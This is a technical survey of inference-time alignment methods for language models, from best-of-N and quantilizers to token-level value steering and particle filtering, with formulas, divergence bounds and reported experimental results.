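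A quantilizer is easy to build for single answers from a language model, although GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* (2024), a reference page, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing answers until one reaches a threshold score. This is a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of base answers that reach the threshold. The threshold is hard to set because reward-model scores are generally comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A fixed threshold might accept half the answers to an easy question and one in 10,000 to a hard one, so the limit on expected harm would vary from 2 to 10,000 times that of the base model.

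A decoder can avoid setting a threshold by drawing a batch of answers. A comment in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends sampling from the trusted distribution and choosing at random among the top fraction of the samples. For example, a decoder could draw 100 answers and return one of the best 10 at random. An answer with base probability *p* appears 100*p* times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so the decoder returns that answer with probability at most 10*p*. Best-of-10 has the same limit and needs only a tenth of the samples, but its average win rate is about 91 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for the batch of 100.

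The comment adds the condition that the operator must trust the model to predict the safe distribution, and gives the example of a language model before any reinforcement learning. Such a model imitates human text, some of which is harmful, so someone still has to measure how often it produces the harm in question.

### Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can increase divergence from the base model for little gain in reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three answers that have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At N = 4, best-of-N raises the middle answer's probability from 20 to 50 per cent, although its reward is low. The mean reward is about 0.24, at a divergence of 0.42 nats. The tilted distribution with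 the same divergence leaves the middle answer near 20 per cent and raises the best one to about a third, for a mean reward of about 0.32.

They propose soft best-of-N, which draws N answers but then picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

$$\Pr(\text{return answer } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At strength zero, soft best-of-N gives the base model's distribution, and at very high strength it becomes best-of-N. At any fixed strength $\lambda$, it approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-N is at most $\sinh^2(\lambda/2)/N$. At strength 4, this bound is about 0.13 nats with 100 samples and 0.013 with 1,000. At strength 10, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples. They also proved that the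 1/N rate cannot be improved in general.

Soft selection also lowers the ceiling on rare answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the base model by

$$\log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\lambda R}}$$

where *R* is the maximum reward and the lowest is zero. The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how much soft best-of-N can multiply the probability of any one answer, since the most favourable case is an answer with reward *R* among rivals with reward zero. However large N becomes, this limit stays below $e^{\lambda R}$. At strength 4 with a maximum reward of 1, that is about 55, so a flaw found in one of 1,000 base answers would reach at most 5.5 per cent. The same limit applies to rare good answers.

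Soft best-of-N has two settings to choose, N and the strength. Khalaf and colleagues designed best-of-Poisson to have only one, μ. The decoder draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, samples that many answers, and returns the highest-scoring one. Averaging over the random number of samples multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile rank *u* by

$$(\mu u + 1)\, e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

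Apart from the slowly changing factor μ*u* + 1, this is an exponential in *u*, as is the tilted distribution when the reward is the percentile rank. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two numerically at equal expected reward and found that best-of-Poisson diverged from the base model by at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted distribution did.

Their result assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed under the base model. Converting any continuous score to percentile ranks satisfies this assumption but changes the target. Best-of-Poisson approximates tilting by rank, so like best-of-N it doesn't account for how much better one answer is than the next. In the example with rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, it would also favour the middle answer too much.

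When answers are scored by percentile rank, ordinary best-of-N is close to optimal. By the formulas above, its divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same win rate by about 0.02 nats at N = 3, where the gap is largest, and by 0.002 nats at N = 16. This may help explain why best-of-N matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same divergence in several experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite. Best-of-Poisson is most useful for mild steering, because μ can take any positive value, whereas the smallest step in best-of-N, from one sample to two, adds 0.19 nats of divergence.

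### Samples and delay

The next table compares the methods on percentile ranks, assuming that the base model rarely repeats an answer. The method in the last row uses rejection sampling to draw exactly from the tilted distribution, which requires knowing each answer's rank.

| Method | Average answers drawn | KL from base (nats) | Win rate | Largest increase in an answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
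| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 16 times |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 15 | 16 | 1.78 | 93.8% | 16 times |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/16, by rewind-and-repeat | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% | 16 times |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.16, by rewind-and-repeat | 6.25 | 1.83 | 92.0% | 6.25 times |
| Exact tilting, strength 17 | 17 | 1.83 | 94.1% | 17 times |

Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N gives a better win rate for a given divergence, and that rewind-and-repeat gives more reward for a given amount of computation. For rare harms, the largest possible increase in an answer's probability (the last column) matters more than the divergence. At a divergence of about 1.84 nats, the quantilizer's win rate is two points lower than that of best-of-16, but it can make a harmful answer at most 6.25 times as likely, compared with 16 times for best-of-16, and it draws fewer than half as many answers.

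Methods that need the same number of draws on average can have different delays. Best-of-N and best-of-Poisson fix the number of samples before they start, so they can generate all their candidates in parallel. With best-of-Poisson this number varies between queries, with a standard deviation of about 4 at μ = 15. Rewind-and-repeat, in its basic form, generates answers one after another. With *q* = 1/16, half of all queries finish within 11 draws, but about 1 in 22 needs more than 48. An operator can shorten the wait by drawing in parallel batches, which wastes some answers, or can cap the number of draws and decide what to return when none passes.

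Selecting among complete answers is also useful in training. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-N outputs so that a single sample would have some of the benefit of choosing among several. Customers who have only API access to a model can run best-of-N themselves. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that uses driver feedback to improve another company's in-car assistant.

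Long answers are harder to improve this way. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues study a simplified model in which an answer consists of independent parts and its reward is the average of their rewards. With 100 parts, good and bad ones mostly cancel out, so the whole answer's reward has only a tenth of the standard deviation of a single part's reward. If rewards are roughly normal, the best of 16 complete answers beats the average by about 0.18 of a part's standard deviation. Choosing the best of 16 candidates for each part would raise the gain to about 1.77 standard deviations with the same number of generated tokens, but the divergence would be 100 times as large. The researchers acknowledge that real text does not consist of independent parts. Selecting part by part also requires a scorer that can judge unfinished answers.

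## Steering token by token and block by block

Early methods scored unfinished text with classifiers for a single attribute, such as toxicity or topic. Later methods can steer towards any reward, and some choose among short blocks of text instead of single tokens.

### Classifiers for a single attribute

A decoder that reweights the next token needs a score for every candidate. An ordinary classifier gives one score per run, so a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens would take 20,000 runs at each step. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to two runs by training a small language model to write in either of two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic, depending on a label at the start of the text. Running the model once with each label gives the probability of every next token in each class. Bayes' rule then gives, for each candidate token, the probability that the text would belong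 to the desired class. The decoder multiplies the token's base probability by this class probability, raised to a power that sets the strength of the steering. Adding a scorer with 345 million parameters to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion, increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. An earlier method, which used a classifier's gradients to change the model's internal states, took 3.1 seconds.

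Comparing two classes also cancels what they have in common. A scorer trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and negative labels, so the word gains no advantage.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models: an expert $p^+$, fine-tuned on desirable text, and an anti-expert $p^-$, fine-tuned on undesirable text. The decoder samples from

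$$q(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

At α = 2, if the anti-expert gives a token four times the probability that the expert does, the token's base probability is divided by 16 before renormalising. The researchers drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. With GPT-2 Large alone, an automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52 per cent of prompts. Steering with experts of the same size reduced this to 13 per cent, and much smaller experts reduced it to 12 per cent. Sampling directly from the non-toxic expert reduced it only to 46 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. When human raters compared single continuations, they judged the steered one less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points.

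Neither method directly predicts how the text will end. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from a fragment whether the finished text would have an attribute *a*. They labelled every prefix of a training text with the attribute of the whole, and decoded with

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, P(a \mid y_{\le t})$$

If the classifier gave the exact probability that the base model's continuation would have the attribute, this rule would sample exactly from the base model's distribution conditioned on the attribute. This is the exact-tilting identity applied to a reward that either accepts or rejects each finished text.

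In one test, the decoder had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added their log-probabilities. Given 154 first lines, the base model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded on 21 per cent, and FUDGE succeeded on 44 per cent. In one example, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the decoder added "pretty", which filled the eighth and ninth and left the tenth for "clear". Yang and Klein warn that the method cannot guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute, because the classifier is approximate and the decoder evaluates only the 200 most probable tokens.

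### Training a value model for controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues extended this approach from attributes to rewards, and compared two ways to train the value model.

The first follows FUDGE. The base model writes a complete answer, the reward model scores it, and the value model learns to predict that score from every prefix. For one answer, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t} \left( V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y) \right)^2$$

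Each score is a noisy label, because the same fragment could have ended differently. But the prediction that minimises average squared error is the mean, so with enough answers the value model should learn the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under regularity assumptions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values.

Their second method, CD-Q, replaces the final score with a target computed one token ahead:

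$$v_t = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}\, z)$$

At the end of an answer, the target is the reward. This is a Bellman equation, the standard relation in reinforcement learning between the value of a situation and the values of those that can follow it. Each training update treats the target as a fixed number.

Suppose the base model continues "The president of South Africa is" with "Cyril" 70 per cent of the time and "Jacob" 30 per cent, and that these lead to rewards of 1 and 0. Under the first method, the fragment's label is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, and the value model must average many examples to reach 0.7. The Bellman target is 0.7 immediately if the value model already scores both names correctly. If it wrongly scores "Jacob" at 0.5, the target becomes 0.85, so errors at later tokens spread to earlier ones.

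The first method needs fresh answers from the base model as training data. The second can learn from any source of scored answers, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training.

### Reweighting tokens or selecting blocks

Token-level control weights each token's base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$. For the soup prompt, suppose a politeness scorer gives the five tokens in the table values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 4$, the probability of "good" rises from 50 to 77 per cent and that of "awful" falls from 8 to 0.5 per cent.

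Blockwise selection applies best-of-N to short blocks of the answer. The decoder samples K continuations of M tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until a selected block ends the answer. When K equals N, it generates about as many tokens as best-of-N, but the user can start reading once the first block of M tokens is selected.

Each selection moves the output further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by the best-of-N formula multiplied by the number of blocks:

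$$\mathrm{KL} \le \left( \log K - \frac{K-1}{K} \right) \times \text{number of blocks}$$

With K = 16 and four blocks, the bound is about 7.3 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for one selection among 16 complete answers. The next table applies the formula to a 128-token answer. Each selection has a ceiling of a factor of K, and the last column gives the product of these ceilings over all the blocks.

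| Block length M | Selections | KL bound, K = 4 | KL bound, K = 16 | Largest increase in an answer's probability, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (whole answer) | 1 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 4 times |
| 64 | 2 | 1.27 | 3.67 | 16 times |
| 32 | 4 | 2.55 | 7.34 | 256 times |
| 16 | 8 | 5.09 | 14.7 | 65,536 times |
| 8 | 16 | 10.2 | 29.4 | 4.3 billion times |

Using shorter blocks can produce answers the base model almost never writes. It also weakens the protection that best-of-N gives against a scorer that ranks rare, harmful answers highly.

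### What controlled decoding achieved

Mudgal and colleagues steered PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in a Google family, with value models fine-tuned from the same model. Their first reward was the logarithm of the response's length, which a program can measure exactly. With K = 6, blockwise selection by CD-Q reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-N with N = 50. This is possible because the two methods have similar KL bounds under the formulas, 2.88 nats for three selections among six candidates and 2.93 for one selection among 50. The ceilings differ more, at 216 times for the blockwise method and 50 times for best-of-N.

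Token-level control also produced longer answers at a given divergence than three training methods, including PPO and DPO. In blockwise selection, however, the value model trained on finished answers did much worse than CD-Q. The researchers suspect this was because its length predictions were much noisier.

The second reward was a model trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the steered replies with unsteered ones. Token-level control performed only slightly better than the training methods. Blockwise selection improved the replies substantially with either value model but did not match best-of-N. For summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection beat a preference-training method called IPO but again fell short of best-of-N.

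The value models were weak. On 1,500 test pairs of complete replies, the reward model picked the reply that people preferred 71 per cent of the time, and both value models did so about 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to noisy training data. Another possible cause is that the value models learned from replies to Reddit conversations, whereas the reward model learned from the dataset that supplied the test pairs. Complete replies are also easier to score than partial ones, because there is no remaining text to predict.

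A weak value model probably harms token-level decoding more than block-level decoding. Replies that differ by one token often have nearly equal values, so the model's errors can easily exceed the difference. Blocks of 32 tokens have more room to differ, and the decoder needs only their ranking. This would fit the researchers' finding that shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for a given divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency advantage over best-of-N would disappear.

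Other experiments tested how easily a value model combines with other components:

- **A different base model.** Although value depends on the base model, CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-N without retraining when it steered two other PaLM 2 models, one on length and one on helpfulness and harmlessness.
- **Two objectives.** Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. Adding a penalty for length during decoding kept them at their original length, but lowered the win rate.
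- **A DPO-trained model.** Blockwise selection with K = 8 on top of DPO gave about the same win rate and divergence as K = 32 on the original model. Of the total divergence of about 5 nats, half came from DPO and half from decoding.

At K = 4, the DPO model did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness with blockwise selection and with best-of-N, so the main benefit of blockwise selection in this case was that text appeared sooner. Because steering improved safety inconsistently, Mudgal and colleagues call for "extreme caution" in applying such techniques to safety.

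### Reward models on unfinished answers

Training a separate value model takes effort, and a developer may already have a reward model. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied one directly to prefixes. At each step, their decoder takes the *k* most probable tokens, appends each to the text and computes

$$s(v) = \text{base-model score of } v + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t}\, v)$$

It then picks the token with the highest total, or samples among the candidates. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, *k* = 10 and *w* = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56 per cent higher than with greedy decoding. This figure is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero and the same model both steered and graded the text. With GPT-4 as judge, the steered answer won or tied in 64 per cent of comparisons. As *w* increased, even the steering model's score for the finished answers eventually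 fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term rewards at the expense of the whole answer.

A reward model trained on complete answers can give a prefix a misleading score for two reasons. First, its training compares only finished answers, so the loss doesn't determine how it should score half a sentence. Second, decoding should be guided by how good the answer is likely to become, but even a reward model that graded fragments perfectly as answers would score the text as though it ended there. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the text so far is "Run it under cool water". A full stop would make this an acceptable short answer, while the word "for" would leave it incomplete but could lead to the more useful "for 20 minutes".

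One remedy is to let the base model continue each candidate before scoring it. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) tested this with greedy continuations of 32 tokens, on a task where each sentence had to include a given set of words. The share of Falcon-7B-instruct's sentences that contained every word rose from 62 to 80 per cent. Decoding became slower because the model had to generate many continuations that were then discarded.

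Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared these approaches on two small models. Transfer Q\* looks ahead several tokens before scoring. The value models in the last two rows learned from existing answers scored by a reward model. Each number is the average score from another reward model over 100 prompts, and higher is better.

| Source of the signal | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | Qwen3-1.7B, general requests | Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B, general requests |
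|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Reward model on prefixes (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 | −17.34 | −18.05 |
| Look-ahead (Transfer Q\*) | −4.52 | −2.94 | −18.38 | −18.72 |
| Value model, each prefix fitted to final reward | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Value model, average over prefixes fitted to final reward | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

Scoring prefixes with a reward model helped a little on harmful requests but made Qwen's answers to general requests much worse. Both value models did better in every case. The reward models used for steering, training and grading all come from one series, so they may share errors.

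The method in the last row fits only the average of the predictions along an answer to that answer's reward, so the individual predictions can vary. Hu and colleagues report that fitting every prefix to the same reward gave nearly uniform values after the first few tokens, which are little help in choosing between tokens. Fitting only the average worked better in practice, but it no longer guarantees that a prediction is an expected reward, because many different sets of predictions have the same average.

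### Token-level scorers that worked better

Mudgal and colleagues found little benefit in token-level control for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, had more success on the same preference dataset. They used the same $e^{\lambda V}$ rule but trained the value model with TD(λ), which blends final rewards with Bellman-style targets. They also computed values only for the most probable tokens and gave every other token the average of those values.

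With GPT-4 as judge, the method's chat replies were comparable to those of best-of-128 and beat DPO's 55 per cent of the time. On summaries, the method won 49 per cent of comparisons with best-of-128 while using at most a sixth of the computation. The larger scorer, the training method or the choice of prompts may explain the contrast with the earlier result, but neither set of experiments separates these causes.

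Steering worked better when the value model was more accurate. Han and colleagues checked its predictions against the average reward of ten completions from each fragment. When they increased the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the steered model's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

They also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights were not public, to use a home-search tool. OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable next tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter value model adjusted their scores. With one worked example in the prompt, the success rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent.

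A decoder can combine several value models without further training by adding their weighted predictions, because the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values. Soft values do not have this property in general.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, gave the reward itself a token-level form. Their scorer is a language model $\pi_r$, and the reward of an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities:

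$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They trained it on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the preferred answer would have the higher total. No one has to label individual tokens. In one example, a scorer trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". The decoder samples from

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

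where a smaller β means stronger steering. One run of each model is enough to score the whole vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues proved that any reward can be written in this form, as a log-probability, after subtracting a constant for each prompt. The constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tilted distribution. But the proof covers only the total rewards of complete answers, and the decoder renormalises at every token. As with control by expected reward, this generally gives a distribution over whole answers that differs from the tilted one.

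On 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, GenARM beat ARGS 65 per cent of the time and lost 26 per cent. It won 48 per cent of comparisons with DPO and lost 45 per cent. Generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds, about the same as ARGS, while Transfer Q\* took 131 seconds. A 7-billion-parameter scorer steered a 70-billion-parameter model and recovered more than 70 per cent of the improvement from training the large model with DPO. At every size tested, GenARM outperformed best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

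A tuned model and its untuned original can provide a similar signal. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives

$$\log \frac{q_\lambda(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \lambda r(x,y) - \log Z$$

If training reached its target, the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for a response to the original model's equals the scaled reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This log-ratio is also a sum of token-level terms. The DExperts formula can transfer the effect of tuning a small model to a larger one by using the tuned small model as the expert and the original small model as the anti-expert.

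GenARM needs a separate scorer for each objective that developers want to adjust. *PARM* (2025) uses a single scorer instead. *UniARM* (2026) explains that PARM combines sets of parameters inside that scorer according to the user's chosen weights.

| Method | What supplies the signal | Scorer's work at each token |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | One small model with two class labels | Two runs |
| DExperts | Difference between an expert and an anti-expert | Two runs |
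| FUDGE | Prediction of the finished text's attribute | One score for each of 200 candidates |
| Controlled decoding, token level | Predicted reward of the finished answer | One run |
| ARGS | Reward model applied to the prefix | One score for each of about 10 candidates |
| Value-augmented sampling | Predicted reward of the finished answer | One score for each of the top candidates (20 in the summary tests) |
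| GenARM | Token-level rewards learned from preference pairs | One run |

### Steering at only some positions

All these token-level methods intervene at every step, including steps where the base model's choice is nearly certain or makes no difference to quality. Hu and colleagues steered only where the base model was uncertain. Their decoder measures the entropy of the next-token distribution,

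$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

and applies the value model only when *H* exceeds a threshold. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and tasks. The soup prompt has an entropy of 1.26 nats, so the decoder would steer its next token. If one token had a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, the entropy would be 0.2 and the base model would choose unaided.

Choosing positions by entropy gave better results overall than choosing them at random, steering only the opening tokens, or using the model's attention patterns. In nearly all tests, performance peaked when the decoder steered between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens, and steering more brought no gain or made answers worse. Steering about 20 per cent usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. With 20 to 40 per cent, untuned Qwen3 models equalled or beat the officially tuned versions on most benchmarks. Untuned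 Llama models caught up with their tuned versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, a gap the researchers attribute to the base models' poor fluency.

Sparse steering probably helps because divergence and scorer errors both build up over an answer, and the decoder adds neither where it does not intervene. But a base model can also assign high probability to a bad token. If the token with a probability of 0.95 began a harmful answer, the decoder would not change it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may strongly affect what follows.

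### Using the reward model's gradients

The methods so far choose among tokens or blocks that the base model proposes. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model to propose tokens as well. Its decoder also waits for a position with high entropy, then takes a draft of the next segment and computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the draft's tokens. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how the reward would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. The decoder inserts the token with the best estimate, and the base model continues from it to the next uncertain position. After repeating this a few times, the decoder keeps the segment with the highest reward.

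Lin and Zhang tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had alignment training. In the safety test, an attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and the model had to continue from them. The last column gives the total running time for 100 problems from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless requests | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes for 100 problems |
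|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% | 367 |

ARGS improved all three quality measures here, so scoring prefixes with a reward model does not always reduce quality. The gradient made the most difference in the safety test. When Lin and Zhang replaced it with ordinary sampling of segments, the attack success rate rose from 26 to 38 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about one point. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, the method reduced the attack success rate only from 68 to 59 per cent.

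The method worked with few insertions. On 100 harmful prompts, inserted tokens made up 9.7 per cent of the text at the researchers' preferred setting, and 26 per cent of attacks succeeded. When they raised the entropy threshold, insertions fell to 3.1 per cent of tokens and 38 per cent of attacks succeeded.

This method can insert tokens to which the base model gives almost no probability, so it can escape from a harmful opening that the base model would nearly always continue, and the ceilings on best-of-N and blockwise selection do not apply. If the reward model gives a harmful phrase a high score, the decoder can also insert the phrase's first token where the base model would almost never have written it.

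## Keeping several partial answers and stepping back

Token-level control and blockwise selection never revise text they have already chosen, so an early mistake stays in the answer. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this risk by developing several partial answers in parallel and dropping the weak ones. Backtracking decoders can delete tokens they have already written.

### Resampling partial answers

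Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, is a sampling method that engineers have long used for tasks such as working out a robot's position. In text generation, each particle is a partial answer. The decoder repeats three steps:

1. Extend each of the N particles by a token or a short block sampled from the base model.
2. Give each particle a weight, which is its value after the extension divided by its value before.
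3. Draw N particles at random from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

In the last round, the decoder uses each finished answer's score instead of the value, then returns one answer, sampled with probability proportional to its final weight.

Suppose a decoder has four partial solutions to a maths problem and has just extended each by one line.

| Particle | Value before | Value after | Weight | Chance in each draw | Expected copies |
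|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 50% | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |

Four draws might give A, C, A and B. D then disappears, and the two copies of A can continue differently from the next line on. Even A has a 6 per cent chance of disappearing. The weights are ratios because earlier rounds already accounted for the earlier values. B has twice the value of D, but both have just lost half their value, so they get the same weight.

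### Learning the twist

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls the value in these weights a twist function. The best twist for sampling from the tilted distribution is *W*, the average exponentiated reward of a fragment's continuations. A poor twist wastes particles, but the final weights use the actual reward, so the output still approaches that distribution as the number of particles grows.

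Their training method, contrastive twist learning, adjusts the twist ψ until the base model's fragments, reweighted by ψ, have the same distribution as the beginnings of target answers. At each length, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left[\nabla \log \psi\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\left[\nabla \log \psi\right]$$

Training raises the twist on beginnings of target answers and lowers it on fragments that the current twist favours. These two adjustments cancel when the favoured fragments have the same distribution as the beginnings of target answers. Target answers may be too rare to collect, so researchers can generate complete answers with the current twist and weight them by their actual reward. The loss is especially high when the twist nearly rules out a fragment that often begins a target answer, which should make the decoder less likely to drop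 good answers that look unpromising at first.

The decoder can also use the twist to choose tokens, sampling each with probability proportional to its base probability times its twist, as in token-level control. The weight then becomes the normaliser for that step divided by the fragment's previous twist. Control by expected reward misses the whole-answer target because these normalisers differ, and resampling corrects for the differences.

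### Testing samples with two bounds

Multiplying together the average weights from each round gives an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant *Z*. If the score is 1 for toxic text and 0 for everything else, *Z* is the probability that the base model writes toxic text, so the procedure can also estimate how often a model produces undesirable text.

The average logarithm of this estimate is at most log *Z*, which gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the particles and keep it through every resampling. The average logarithm is then at least log *Z*.

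For example, suppose a model produces some behaviour once in 10,000 answers, so log *Z* is −9.2. A run with 100 plain samples and no resampling will almost always find no instances and estimate zero. With a planted instance, it will estimate at least 1 in 100, which has a logarithm of −4.6. With a million samples, runs with and without the planted instance will both find about 100 instances and nearly agree. The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction, between the decoder's output and the target. A gap of 0.1 nats therefore means that the samples are close to the target.

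Zhao and colleagues tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They targeted stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic, and finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Weighting complete samples from the base model generally found none. Resampling with a learned twist eventually made the bounds converge, and using the twist to choose tokens did so with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling made no further difference once the twist was used to choose tokens.

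On a milder version of the task, single samples diverged from the target by about 1.1 nats in both directions with contrastive training, and by 3.2 and 2.0 with FUDGE's training method. PPO did slightly better than contrastive training in the direction that penalises writing the wrong stories (0.98), but worse in the direction that penalises missing some of the right ones (1.32). When the task was to fill in text before a given ending, a method that trains the model itself on exact target samples had roughly half the divergence of contrastive training.

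The upper bound is hard to obtain for very rare behaviour because it requires first finding an exact example. A low lower bound alone may only mean that the particles missed the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also warn that changing one sign turns a method for sampling harmless text into one for sampling harmful text.

### Particle filtering for reasoning

*Rollout Roulette* (2025) applied particle filtering to reasoning by converting a process reward model's scores into resampling weights. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026), Golowich, Chen and colleagues compared this approach with best-of-N on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They ran each method 100 times per problem, using a small Qwen2.5 model, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 32 particles or samples. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, so its higher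 average was not due to just a few of them.

Particle filtering fails when the particles become too similar. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes this to process reward models that are overconfident early in a solution. If one of four particles gets 97 per cent of the total weight, there is an 89 per cent chance that all four draws will copy it. The paper's proposed method preserves diversity and looks ahead before pruning. It improved results on the 2025 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, at every number of particles tested.

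Repeated copying also removes a limit of best-of-N, which can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. Suppose a value model strongly favours one harmful answer of 100 tokens, and the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of one half. With eight particles, at least one takes the favoured token 99.6 per cent of the time at each step, and resampling then replaces the others with copies of it. The decoder produces the whole answer about two-thirds of the time, although its probability under the base model is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. By the end all eight particles are usually identical, so even an accurate final score cannot select a different answer.

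More particles reduce this danger, but the guarantees require a very large number. Golowich and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For an answer of *H* steps, they prove that the distance from the target is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\, (C_{\chi^2} + 1)}{N}}$$

where $C_{\text{act}}$ is the action-level coverage coefficient and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the value model's errors. With 100 steps, a coverage coefficient of 2 and a perfect value model, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes two million particles. This is only an upper bound, but they also prove that at least on the order of √*H* particles can be necessary with perfect values. Rejecting single tokens would then be exact with one particle. Resampling does worse because it makes particles compete, and good ones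 sometimes lose by chance. A variant that accepts or rejects each extension separately avoids the problem.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, relate the computation needed to the value model's Bellman error, which is how far a partial answer's value is from the average value of its one-step extensions. If this error is at most proportional to 1/*T* for an answer of *T* steps, the computation grows polynomially with *T*. Without that bound, it can grow exponentially. An error of 0.5 per cent per step compounds to at most a factor of 2.7 over 200 steps, while an error of 5 per cent can compound to a factor of about 17,000.

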